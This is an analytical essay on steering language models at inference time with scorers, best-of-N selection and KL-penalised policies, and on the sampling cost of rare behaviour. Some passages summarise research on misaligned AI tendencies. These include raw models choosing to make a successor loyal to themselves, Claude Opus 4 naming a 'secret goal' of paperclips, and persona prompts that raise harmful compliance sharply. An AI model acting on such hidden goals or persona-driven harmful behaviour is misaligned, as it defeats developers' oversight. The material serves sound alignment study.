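Normalization mattered. In a typical batch, the standard deviation was 0.0050 for harmlessness scores and 0.0008 for honesty scores. With equal weights and no normalization, the honesty scorer would have about 9% of the influence instead of a third. When Karmakar and colleagues turned normalization off, judged honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196, while safety barely changed. They attribute this to the scorers with larger spreads outweighing the honesty scorer. But honesty was just as poor, at 0.396, when the honesty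 scorer had all the weight and no other scorer could outweigh it. Turning normalization off also let the tournament ratings outweigh the scorers by about 524 to 1 in the final draw, which probably explains much of the damage.

The evidence also covers only three objectives, one family of models and a judge from that same family. When the judge rated identical replies twice, its harmfulness ratings correlated at 0.98 but its helpfulness ratings at only 0.27. The system generates 2.13 tokens per second, compared with the backbone's 24.5, so a 500-token reply takes about four minutes instead of 20 seconds.

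### Setting the weight from a safety budget

With two scorers, someone still has to choose the weights. Chittepu and colleagues, whose score is helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness, let the developer set a budget for average harmfulness and then compute λ. The calculation uses the tilted distribution, where the average cost c changes with λ at the rate

d(average c)/dλ = −(average variance of c) / β

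and the variance is taken over replies to the same prompt. Since a variance can't be negative, raising λ never raises the average cost, and a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the budget. The formula also shows when the weight has no effect. If all the replies a model gives to a prompt are equally harmful, the variance is zero and λ makes no difference.

They fitted λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each, then used best-of-20 to select replies. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where more negative numbers mean less harm, the results were:

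| Budget for average cost | Fitted λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

As the budget approaches the limit of what the base model can produce, the required weight rises steeply, and beyond that limit no weight is enough. A Qwen model of the same size produced more harmful replies to begin with, so it had a looser budget of 0.8, and its fitted weight λ was 2.0. The fitted weight is therefore specific to one combination of model and scorers, and a developer who changes the model has to fit it again.

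The measured effect of λ depended on the judge. Scores from separate reward and cost models showed a clear trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings showed almost none for best-of-N at λ = 0, 0.6 or 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, since its ratings of them correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did rise steadily with λ in a method that steers generation token by token.

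### Objectives that bid for influence

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, borrow a model from economics in which several principals pay one agent. Here the principals are the objectives and the agent is the frozen language model. At every token, objective j has a reward qⱼ for each of the 50 most probable candidates and offers a payment yⱼ between zero and wⱼqⱼ, where wⱼ is the user's weight for that objective. The payments for each candidate add up to its score, and the model responds with π, the tilted distribution for that score. Each objective's payoff is the average of wⱼqⱼ − yⱼ under π, so paying more for its preferred tokens makes them likelier but leaves it less of the weighted reward when they are chosen. An algorithm adjusts the payments in turn until none can be improved.

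Chen and colleagues object to combining several objectives into one score because this can hide conflicts between them. Yet they prove that their game's outcome maximizes the ordinary weighted sum of rewards, minus two penalties. One is the usual KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives, and the other discourages making any candidate token much rarer than it was. The game therefore affects how far the model moves more than the objective it pursues.

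On helpfulness and harmlessness, with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, the method scored 261 on a standard measure of the range and quality of trade-offs, against 114 for the best alternative. However, the reward models that graded the results had also supplied the initial rewards. With humor as a third objective, the method barely led on the same measure, 7.26 to 7.17, and it did worse than the alternative at trading harmlessness against humor. It took 67 seconds per prompt, against 22 for a simpler method using the same reward models.

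The clearest change in objective appears in one of their examples, a conversation about music classes for babies. Putting all the weight on helpfulness produced serious advice, while putting it all on humor produced banter about music from different decades. The simpler method made the same switch, with emojis. With both methods, changing the weights noticeably changed the response, but one conversation is not enough to establish that a system pursues humor in general.

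All three systems reduce each candidate to numerical scores before choosing. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) instead queries a model that compares two replies directly. This allows preferences that no single score can represent, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Swiss-Knife's tournament doesn't allow such preferences, because it computes each match from scores.

### What each new objective requires

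Swiss-Knife switches objectives in 0.05 milliseconds, but only to ones that already have a scorer. To add a fourth objective, such as brevity in medical answers, someone has to collect pairs of better and worse answers and train another adapter on the 7B backbone. Chittepu and colleagues likewise trained their reward and cost models on human preference labels. Methods that steer token by token often also need a new value function, which predicts the score an unfinished reply will lead to.

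Chen and colleagues call their method training-free because it reuses reward models from an earlier method. Training each reward model took 1.6 hours on one graphics processor. In the same experiments, training an adapter that fine-tunes the base model directly toward one objective also took 1.6 hours, so the scorer approach moved the training to another component without shortening it.

Separate scorers still have advantages. A developer who has three of them can, at least in principle, combine them in any proportion without a training run for each mix. A scorer can also be used with models other than the one it was built for. Chen and colleagues used their 7B reward models to steer a 65B version of Alpaca and again got better trade-offs than the alternatives did.

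Training a scorer gives it skills as well as an objective. To prefer correct medical advice, it has to distinguish that advice from plausible mistakes, and it may also carry values from its own pretraining. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied verification with 37 models on nine benchmarks, using ordinary language models as verifiers. A verifier read a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and labeled the answer correct or incorrect. Among the 21 post-trained models, better problem solvers also tended to be more accurate verifiers.

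A verifier's usefulness depends on the model that proposes the answers as well as on the verifier's own accuracy. Lu and colleagues define a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right half the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 75% of accepted answers are correct, for a gain of 25 points. If another model is also right half the time, but the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the gain is only 10 points.

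This second pattern is typical when a model checks its own work. Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest with self-checking and largest when the solver and scorer came from different model families. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Testing a scorer with one base model therefore doesn't establish how well it will work with others.

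Using a language model as a verifier makes the objective very easy to change, since the developer only has to rewrite the verifier's instructions. But much of the system's competence may then come from the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) notes that developers often use strong, typically closed, frontier models as verifiers. If a frontier model picks the best of a small model's answers, the result is weak evidence of whether the small model could supply that competence on its own.

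### Exact checkers

An exact checker needs much less competence. A few lines of code can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve one. In formal mathematics, a single proof checker works for every theorem, so changing the objective only requires a new statement to prove.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, changing the scorer for each one without retraining the language model. In AlphaEvolve, the model rewrites programs, and the system scores each program by running it and gives the better ones back to the model for further changes. Each scorer is ordinary deterministic code, usually written by the user. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The system matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several.

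*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) illustrates how little has to change between problems. In a simple geometric example, the model rewrites a function that proposes the centers of circles, while the checker rejects malformed answers and returns the radius. Only the function and the checker depend on geometry. The mathematician still has to write a checker whose score reflects the intended problem, which can require expertise. Checkers are easy to plug in, but each one works only for its own problem. *EPOCH* (2026), a paper on automated discovery, describes the specialized validators in such systems as "essential rather than interchangeable".

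### A standard for a clean swap

A clean swap of scorers should meet four conditions. First, the base model, prompts and sampling settings stay the same. Second, the new scorer needs no training and no fitting to the base model. Third, the scorer adds little competence of its own. Fourth, over many prompts, the outputs shift toward the new objective, as measured by something other than the scorer. If the scorer measures the objective exactly, a separate measure isn't needed.

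| System | Only the scorer changes | No new training or fitting | Scorer adds little competence | Shift in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | Yes | No | No | Small and inconsistent |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Depends on the judge |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Large with two objectives, but graded by its own reward models |
| Language model with new instructions as verifier | Yes | Yes | No | Lu and colleagues tested only correctness |
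| AlphaEvolve | No | Yes | Yes | Exact |

Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion system has better evidence of a real shift than any of the three multi-objective systems, because it changed human participants' opinions. But its scorer was a fine-tuned language model, so it fails the second and third conditions. AlphaEvolve nearly qualifies as a clean swap, but it fails the first condition because users also give the model expert advice about each problem.

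Best-of-N with a simple exact scorer can meet all four. A developer could ask a model for a sorting program, draw 100 candidates, discard those that fail the tests, and return either the fastest or the shortest. Switching objectives takes a line of code, and the same method would produce consistently faster or shorter programs for other programming tasks. The choice is narrow, though, because every candidate is still an attempt at the program the prompt asked for.

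## Whether the sampling distribution is neutral between objectives

The argument's second premise is that the base model contributes competence and no objective of its own. For that to be true, the sampling distribution has to be neutral between the objectives a scorer might supply. "Neutral" could mean any of three things:

- Full support: every possible output has a nonzero probability.
- Equal cost: opposite objectives take the same amount of selection to reach.
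- No goals: the model has no goal-directed tendencies of its own.

Almost every language model has full support, meaning that it gives every finite text a nonzero probability. This is because the last step of the network computes token probabilities with a formula that never returns exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the tilted distribution also has full support. Some decoding methods give up full support for speed, such as that of Chen and colleagues, which considers only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. But full support does not make a model practical to steer. A program that picks tokens uniformly at random also has full support, yet steering it into giving good financial advice would take an unrealistic amount of computation.

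### Equal KL divergence, unequal results

Best-of-N moves the policy equally far, measured in ranks, whether the scorer favors caution or recklessness, because its KL divergence and win rate don't depend on the scorer when there are no ties.

Best-of-N can reach very different levels on two opposite objectives. Suppose we rate replies to the savings question from −10 (urges the user to buy the stock) to +10 (urges them not to), and the base model's ratings are normally distributed with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Best-of-16 then averages about 6.5 when it selects for caution. With the scorer reversed, it averages about −0.5, which is close to neutral. Averaging −3, as far toward buying as the base model leans toward caution, takes about 450 samples.

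When samples can tie in score, even the KL divergence from the original model differs between objectives. Take the earlier model that refuses a request 10% of the time. Best-of-8 with a scorer that favors refusals raises the refusal rate to 57%, with a KL divergence of 0.67 nats. With a scorer that favors answers, the model answers practically every time, and the divergence is only 0.11 nats.

### The base model's log-probability as a second objective

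The RLHF objective shows what the base model contributes. By the definition of KL divergence,

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π₀(y)

where H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more outputs. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) + β ln π₀(y)] + β H(π)

The policy therefore maximizes the scorer's score plus β times the base model's log-probability, plus a bonus for variety. This has the same form as Chittepu and colleagues' score for helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness, with improbability in place of harmfulness. The combined system behaves as if it had a second objective, to write what the base model would have written. The algebra doesn't require the model to want anything, and it would be the same if π₀ were a table of word frequencies.

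We can put a price on this second objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes the optimal policy in logarithms:

ln π*(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Two outputs are equally likely under π* if the one that is less likely under the base model has a reward higher by β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. If it is a billion times less likely than the other, its reward must be higher by β ln 10⁹, or about 20.7β. The same calculation works for whole kinds of reply, such as refusals, if all replies of a kind get the same reward.

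The size of a 20.7β gap depends on the penalty coefficient β. With β = 1, the gap is 20.7 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that people prefer the unlikely output by a billion to one. With β = 0.1, the gap is 2.07 points, so it is enough for 89% of people to prefer that output. A weaker penalty makes the base model's probabilities easier to override, but it also lets the policy move further from the base model, which keeps the text coherent.

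Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N, so it needs roughly a billion samples or more to offset billion-to-one odds against an output. The base model's tendencies still determine any feature of the output that doesn't affect the score.

### Whether a text predictor has goals

The best argument for neutrality concerns goals. A raw model learns to predict text by people who wanted incompatible things. It has to continue a speech for a tax cut as accurately as one against it, and pretraining doesn't reward making either more persuasive than its author would have. Its predictions also don't affect the training text that follows, so pretraining never directly rewards it for steering events. Characters in its stories have goals, but it can write a scene where the villain fails as easily as one where the villain wins. On this view, a good enough predictor can write for characters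 with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. This resembles the orthogonality thesis, but applies to the characters rather than the model.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call these characters personas. They argue that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character. They leave open whether there is any agency behind it. On what they call the operating system view, the model is like a simulation engine that predicts what the Assistant would probably do and has no goals of its own. On the opposing "shoggoth" view, the model plays the Assistant for its own reasons. If the shoggoth view is right, that would be a problem for selection, because all N candidates could carry the same hidden slant, and a scorer can only choose among them.

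Even if the operating system view is right, it doesn't show that all objectives are equally easy to reach. A model that can imitate any author still gives some authors more probability than others for a given prompt, and it learns those probabilities from its training data. A defender can correctly reply that the prompt can specify the author, but then the objective comes partly from the prompt rather than entirely from the scorer.

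The Cosmos Institute essay *Alignment By Default?* argues against neutrality more directly. Human text is full of evaluation, since a promise commits the speaker and an excuse admits that there was a standard to meet. A model can't learn to predict such text well without learning how people make such evaluations. The essay therefore claims that a model acquires competence and human norms together, and that pretraining leaves a "normative prior" from which post-training selects. It accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a claim about possible minds but argues that it is misleading for language models.

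The essay discusses the objection that modeling norms is different from being bound by them. An actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not thereby a saint. Cosmos Institute replies that the model's most probable outputs still reflect the norms in its training data, even though other outputs remain available. For selection, both points can be right. A scorer can pick out outputs that depart from those norms, but they may be so rare that finding one takes many samples. To learn how rare they are, we have to look at what models produce.

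### The defaults of raw models

A simple test is to see what models write when given no topic. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026) reports on a study that removed the usual chat formatting and prompted models with fragments such as "Actually," or a single full stop. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models wrote more literary text (9.1%), DeepSeek's models often produced religious content, and Qwen's often produced multiple-choice questions. These patterns persisted across fragments. However, a tendency to write about a topic isn't an objective, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS only in post-trained form, so some of its tendencies may come from post-training.

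The values in a model's output can drift toward a default even when the prompt expresses different ones. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran et al., 2026) describes a 2021 test in which an early raw version of GPT-3 was asked to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, much of it American. The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique into dating advice that treated the sexes as essentially different. A humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel became an argument for immigration control. Summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the wording.

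Johnson and colleagues chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, and they noticed the model's quality change partway through the study. Their cases therefore show that drift happens but not how often. In best-of-N, a scorer that rates faithfulness to the source could correct the drift if at least one candidate is faithful, but a scorer that rates brevity would not.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly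 in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The raw models then had to predict which of two actions an AI assistant would take. In one scenario, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in the other.

| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
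|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues call this tendency an alignment prior, the distribution over aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when it plays a given persona. Going from 45% to 9% lowers the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 2.1. With a KL penalty, a scorer that favored misaligned choices would have to give them an extra 2.1β of reward to compensate.

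If every question had the average rate in these figures, best-of-4 on the ordinary model would give the aligned choice 96% of the time with a scorer for alignment, and the misaligned choice 91% of the time with a scorer for misalignment. The two objectives therefore need similar amounts of sampling. On the model trained on text about well-behaved AI, the rates would be 99.99% and 31%. The training that made the model safer also made it less neutral, which suggests that a developer shouldn't want neutrality between all objectives.

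Real rates vary from question to question, so actual selection would give somewhat different numbers. The models were also small, each was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real task. But the experiment varied the training text and measured the result, so it is much stronger evidence of cause than differences between commercial models are.

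### Post-trained models

Deployed systems usually sample from post-trained models, which play a particular character by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, play 275 roles such as consultant, bard and ghost. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers computed while processing text, and looked for the main dimensions along which these varied between roles. In all three models, the dimension with the most variation separated roles like evaluator and consultant from theatrical or fantastical ones. The default Assistant was close to the professional end of this dimension and nearer the middle of the others.

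To see where this dimension came from, they ran the post-trained Gemma's replies through the raw version of Gemma and found nearly identical dimensions. When they pushed the activations of two raw models toward the Assistant end, the models' completions of sentences such as "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant largely out of helpful human characters that the raw model could already imitate.

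This default is strong in ordinary use, but a prompt can displace it. Given harmful questions with no special prompt, the three models gave harmful replies only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When the prompt assigned a persona likely to comply, the rates rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. Even the smallest gap between these ranges, from 4.5% to 65.3%, is a change of 3.7 in log-odds, which is larger than the effect of training data in Tice and colleagues' comparison. Conversations about a user's emotional problems or the model's own nature also moved the model away from the Assistant, without any attempt to manipulate it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant persona. For a developer using best-of-N, neutrality therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a behavior may be common in the samples being scored under one prompt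 and almost absent under another.

Traces of pretraining can also survive post-training. Marks and colleagues report that when someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to give that goal as making paperclips, the stock example for a misaligned AI. They think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this, and suggest that the model drew on familiar stories about AI.

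Researchers disagree about how much of a raw model's tendencies survive post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, so a raw model's tendencies don't carry over in any simple way.

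Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a learned motivation could be very fragile. They used midtraining, which is extra training on chosen documents between pretraining and post-training, to teach GLM-4.5-Air that dispatchers of trading ships follow a charter of fair rules. This took 190 million tokens of documents. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 dispatching decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit over the charter cut this to 13%.

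The model with the altered examples still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A developer therefore can't reliably learn a base model's tendencies by asking about them, and has to sample the behavior itself.

These results are less reassuring for selection than they appear, because Baines and colleagues overrode the motivation by changing the weights, which best-of-N never does. The results still suggest that a few recent examples can matter more than a large body of earlier text. Post-training may therefore bias a deployed model more than pretraining does, at least for behavior that the post-training examples cover.

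### Scorers that inherit the bias

The scorer can be biased as well as the model that proposes the outputs, because developers usually build reward models by fine-tuning language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers then compared the ranks of two groups of words that psychologists use. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

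For positive prompts, the Llama-based scorers ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based scorers did. For prompts about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama.

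Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that raw Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, which suggests that the scorers inherited it. To check, they trained their own scorers on both models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 preferences to mostly close the gap, and even then, scorers built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma scorers. A pair of public scorers had a large gap even after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

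They also treat the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right, which follows from the second objective described above. Under a KL penalty, replacing base model π₁ with π₂ has exactly the same effect as keeping π₁ and adding

β ln [π₂(y) / π₁(y)]

to the score. In all 21 pairings of post-trained Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, the implicit reward for moving from Gemma to Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. Choosing a base model is therefore partly a choice of objective, even if the developer only meant to choose the more capable one.

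Best-of-N with a Llama model and a Llama-based scorer could apply the same bias twice, first in generating the candidates and then in choosing between them. A scorer from another family might offset some of this bias. That would be a second reason to mix families, besides the larger gains from verification that Lu, Teehan and colleagues found. However, the evidence is mostly about single words. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but a full reply has many other qualities that could affect its score more.

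### Scorers that offset the bias

If the base model rarely produces the responses an objective rates highest, the most accurate scorer may not be the best one to use. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a finding that people perceive most leading models as leaning left. A model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 point and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1 and a scorer that assigns these same values, the tilted policy gives the neutral reply 23% of the time, and the user gets 1.23 points on average. If the scorer exaggerates the difference by assigning 0 and 3, the policy gives the neutral reply 69% of the time, and the user gets 1.69 points on average.

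Wang and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the first player picks a scorer with values between 0 and B and the language model then responds with the tilted distribution. They prove that the best scorer gives B to every reply whose true value is above a threshold and 0 to every reply below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up getting. In the example, B is 3 and the threshold is 1.69, so the neutral reply scores 3 and the left-leaning one scores 0. The limit B stops the scorer from changing any output's probability by more than a factor of e^(B/β), about 20 here.

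They estimate the threshold for each prompt from ten base-model replies and replace the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve. They tested this on methods that steer generation token by token, using Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The shaped scorer gave the highest average reward in every setting they reported. With Llama on one dataset, the average was −0.24 without steering, 1.87 with the original scorer, and 2.04 with the shaped one. GPT-4 judged the shaped version at least as good as the original in about 67% of comparisons, but that figure includes ties, so the advantage may be modest.

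The best scorer therefore depends on the base model. A developer who switches models has to compute new thresholds, even though the user's preferences haven't changed. This counts against the idea that one could write an objective once and attach it to any model.

In principle, a scorer could remove the base model's influence by adding −β ln π₀(y) to the reward. The two log-probability terms would cancel, and the optimal policy would be proportional to e^(r(y)/β). But the policy would also lose the base model's competence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The base model's log-probabilities make the policy unlikely to produce these texts, but they also encode the model's biases about politics or caution. A developer can offset a particular bias, but only after identifying it and finding a way to score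 it separately from quality.

This is the main reason to reject the second premise as it stands. A raw model may well have no goals, but its competence consists of making some texts more probable than others, and those probabilities inevitably favor some objectives. A weaker version of the premise is still defensible, namely that the bias is finite and a strong enough scorer can overcome it.

Best-of-N doesn't benefit from the exaggerated scorer in the political example, because it ignores the size of score differences. With that model, best-of-N needs 11 samples to reach 69% neutral replies under either scorer. To overcome the base model's preferences with best-of-N, a developer has to draw more samples or change the prompt or the model.

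## What it costs to select for rare behavior

The argument's third premise is that selection can reach a wide range of behavior with a practical number of samples. Eleven samples made a large difference in the political example, where one reply in ten was neutral to begin with. Behavior that starts at one reply in a million takes far more samples. To isolate the effect of rarity on the number of samples needed, we can assume that the scorer is an exact verifier, which always recognizes the behavior when it appears. With an imperfect scorer, drawing more samples can even make the results worse, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*

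### The number of samples

Let p be the probability that one sample shows the behavior. A sample fails with probability 1 − p, and because the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

We can also work out W, the average number of samples needed to get the first success. We always draw one sample, and with probability 1 − p it fails and we start over. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

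If each sample has a small probability p of showing the behavior, the first success takes 1/p samples on average, but drawing 1/p samples yields a success only about 63% of the time. For a 95% chance, the probability that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, has to drop to 0.05, which takes about 3/p samples. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p.

| Probability per sample (p) | ln(1/p), in nats | Average wait | Samples for a 95% chance | Time at 1,000 replies per second |
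|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 100 | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 1 million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 100 million | 300 million | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 23.0 | 10 billion | 30 billion | 11 months |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 95 years |

How much sampling is practical depends on how often the system has to succeed. A chat service has to draw new samples for every reply, so even 299 is probably too many. Someone looking for a single proof or program only has to find it once, and might accept several days of sampling.

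### Where the exponential comes from

If a base model shows a behavior with probability p, it takes 1/p samples on average to get one example. A policy that always shows the behavior has a KL divergence of at least D = ln(1/p) nats from the base model, so the average number of samples is e^D, which grows exponentially with this minimum divergence.

The probability p can also shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. Suppose every step of a derivation has to be correct, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time if the earlier ones are right. Then a 50-step derivation is correct about once in 190 samples, a 100-step one about once in 38,000, and a 200-step one about once in 1.4 billion. Small improvements in per-step accuracy compound in the same way, so at 99% per step, 37% of the 100-step derivations are correct.

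How rare an output is depends more on the number of separate chances to go wrong than on the number of words. Once a model has started to refuse a request, the rest of the refusal usually follows, so a refusal of 300 words may be no rarer than one of 30. When there are many chances to go wrong, a system that could check each step and redraw only the failed ones would generate far less text. The 100-step derivation would take about 111 steps' worth of text on average, instead of 38,000 complete attempts.

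Few samples may satisfy strict formatting rules. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write test scripts for the database program SQLite. They checked the scripts against a grammar, a formal set of rules for which texts are valid. Only 2 of 500 scripts (0.4%) passed. At that rate, getting one valid script takes 250 samples on average, and getting 100 takes about 25,000. With just two successes, the true rate could be between about 0.05% and 1.4%. On a second task, which involved XML files, fewer than 1% of samples were valid. Because valid samples were so rare, the researchers left plain rejection sampling out of their main comparison.

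Their setup probably made valid scripts rarer than they had to be. The grammar required a line that set a particular timeout, but the instructions in the prompt didn't mention this requirement. They also used a common sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 10% of the total probability. If the required line started with a discarded token, the model couldn't write it.

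### Whether a better selection rule would help

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove limits on finding rare behavior with few samples that apply to every selection rule, not just best-of-N. A selection rule is any way of choosing one of n independent samples. It may be random, and it may use any information about the samples.

Their proof uses the fact that a rule can return the behavior only if at least one of the n samples shows it, which has probability at most np. The same reasoning applies to any set of outputs, so no rule can make an output more than n times as likely as the base model does. The limit on best-of-N therefore also applies to soft best-of-N, knockout tournaments and rules that use a perfect scorer.

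Rejection sampling comes close to this limit. Suppose a target policy never makes an output more than M times as likely as the base model does. We draw samples from the base model and accept each one with probability equal to its target probability divided by M times its base probability. Accepted samples follow the target policy exactly. Each sample has a 1/M chance of acceptance, so M·ln(1/δ) samples are enough to accept at least one with probability at least 1 − δ. If the target policy always shows a behavior that the base model shows with probability p, and keeps the relative probabilities of the outputs that show it, then M is 1/p, and a 95% chance of accepting at least one sample again takes about 3/p samples.

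The result is less favorable if we know only the KL divergence D between the target and the base model. Block and Polyanskiy show that roughly e^(D/ε) samples are always enough to choose an output whose distribution is within ε of the target, meaning that the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two. For some targets, no selection rule can achieve this with far fewer samples.

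Those difficult targets contain a small amount of very rare behavior. Suppose the target shows a behavior 20% of the time and the base model shows it once in ten million samples. The KL divergence is only 2.7 nats, yet selection needs more than a million samples to show the behavior even 10% of the time. A policy that always shows a behavior that the base model shows 6.6% of the time is also 2.7 nats from the base model, but selecting for that behavior takes only 15 samples on average. KL divergence is an average, so a small value doesn't guarantee that selection takes few samples.

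These limits apply to independent samples from one fixed distribution. They don't apply to systems like AlphaEvolve, which gives the model its earlier attempts to improve, or to systems that combine parts of several candidates, score unfinished text, or change the prompt.

### Why pretraining tends to give good coverage

Coverage, the probability of the outputs one wants, is simply p for a single behavior on a single prompt. Across many prompts, p can vary enormously. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore use a coverage profile:

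Cov_N(π ‖ π₀) = P[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a random prompt and y is a reply from the target policy π. The profile is the share of the target's replies that are at least N times less likely under the base model than under the target, so a high value is bad despite the name.

For example, suppose the base model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on half of all prompts and a one-in-a-million chance on the other half. The target always answers correctly and keeps the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers. At N = 100, the profile is 50%, because the ratio is 10 for the easier prompts and a million for the harder ones. Best-of-100 solves nearly all the easier prompts and almost none of the harder ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, with a number of samples proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the target's success rate by the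 value of the profile at N, up to constant factors.

They also explain why pretraining tends to produce good coverage. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. If a model gives a training text a probability a million times too low, its loss on that text rises by 13.8 nats. A model that did this to many texts would have a much higher loss than a better-fitting one, so training wouldn't produce it. The resulting bound on the coverage profile improves with more data and doesn't explicitly depend on text length.

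Cross-entropy is often a poor predictor of how well best-of-N will work, partly because it adds up over tokens. Suppose a model's predictions differ from the true distribution by only 0.01 nats of KL divergence per token, or 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. If we knew nothing else, the standard bound would require about e¹⁰⁰ samples to bring the coverage failure down to 10%. But the 10 nats could consist of many small errors that barely affect which outputs the model is likely to produce in a feasible number of samples.

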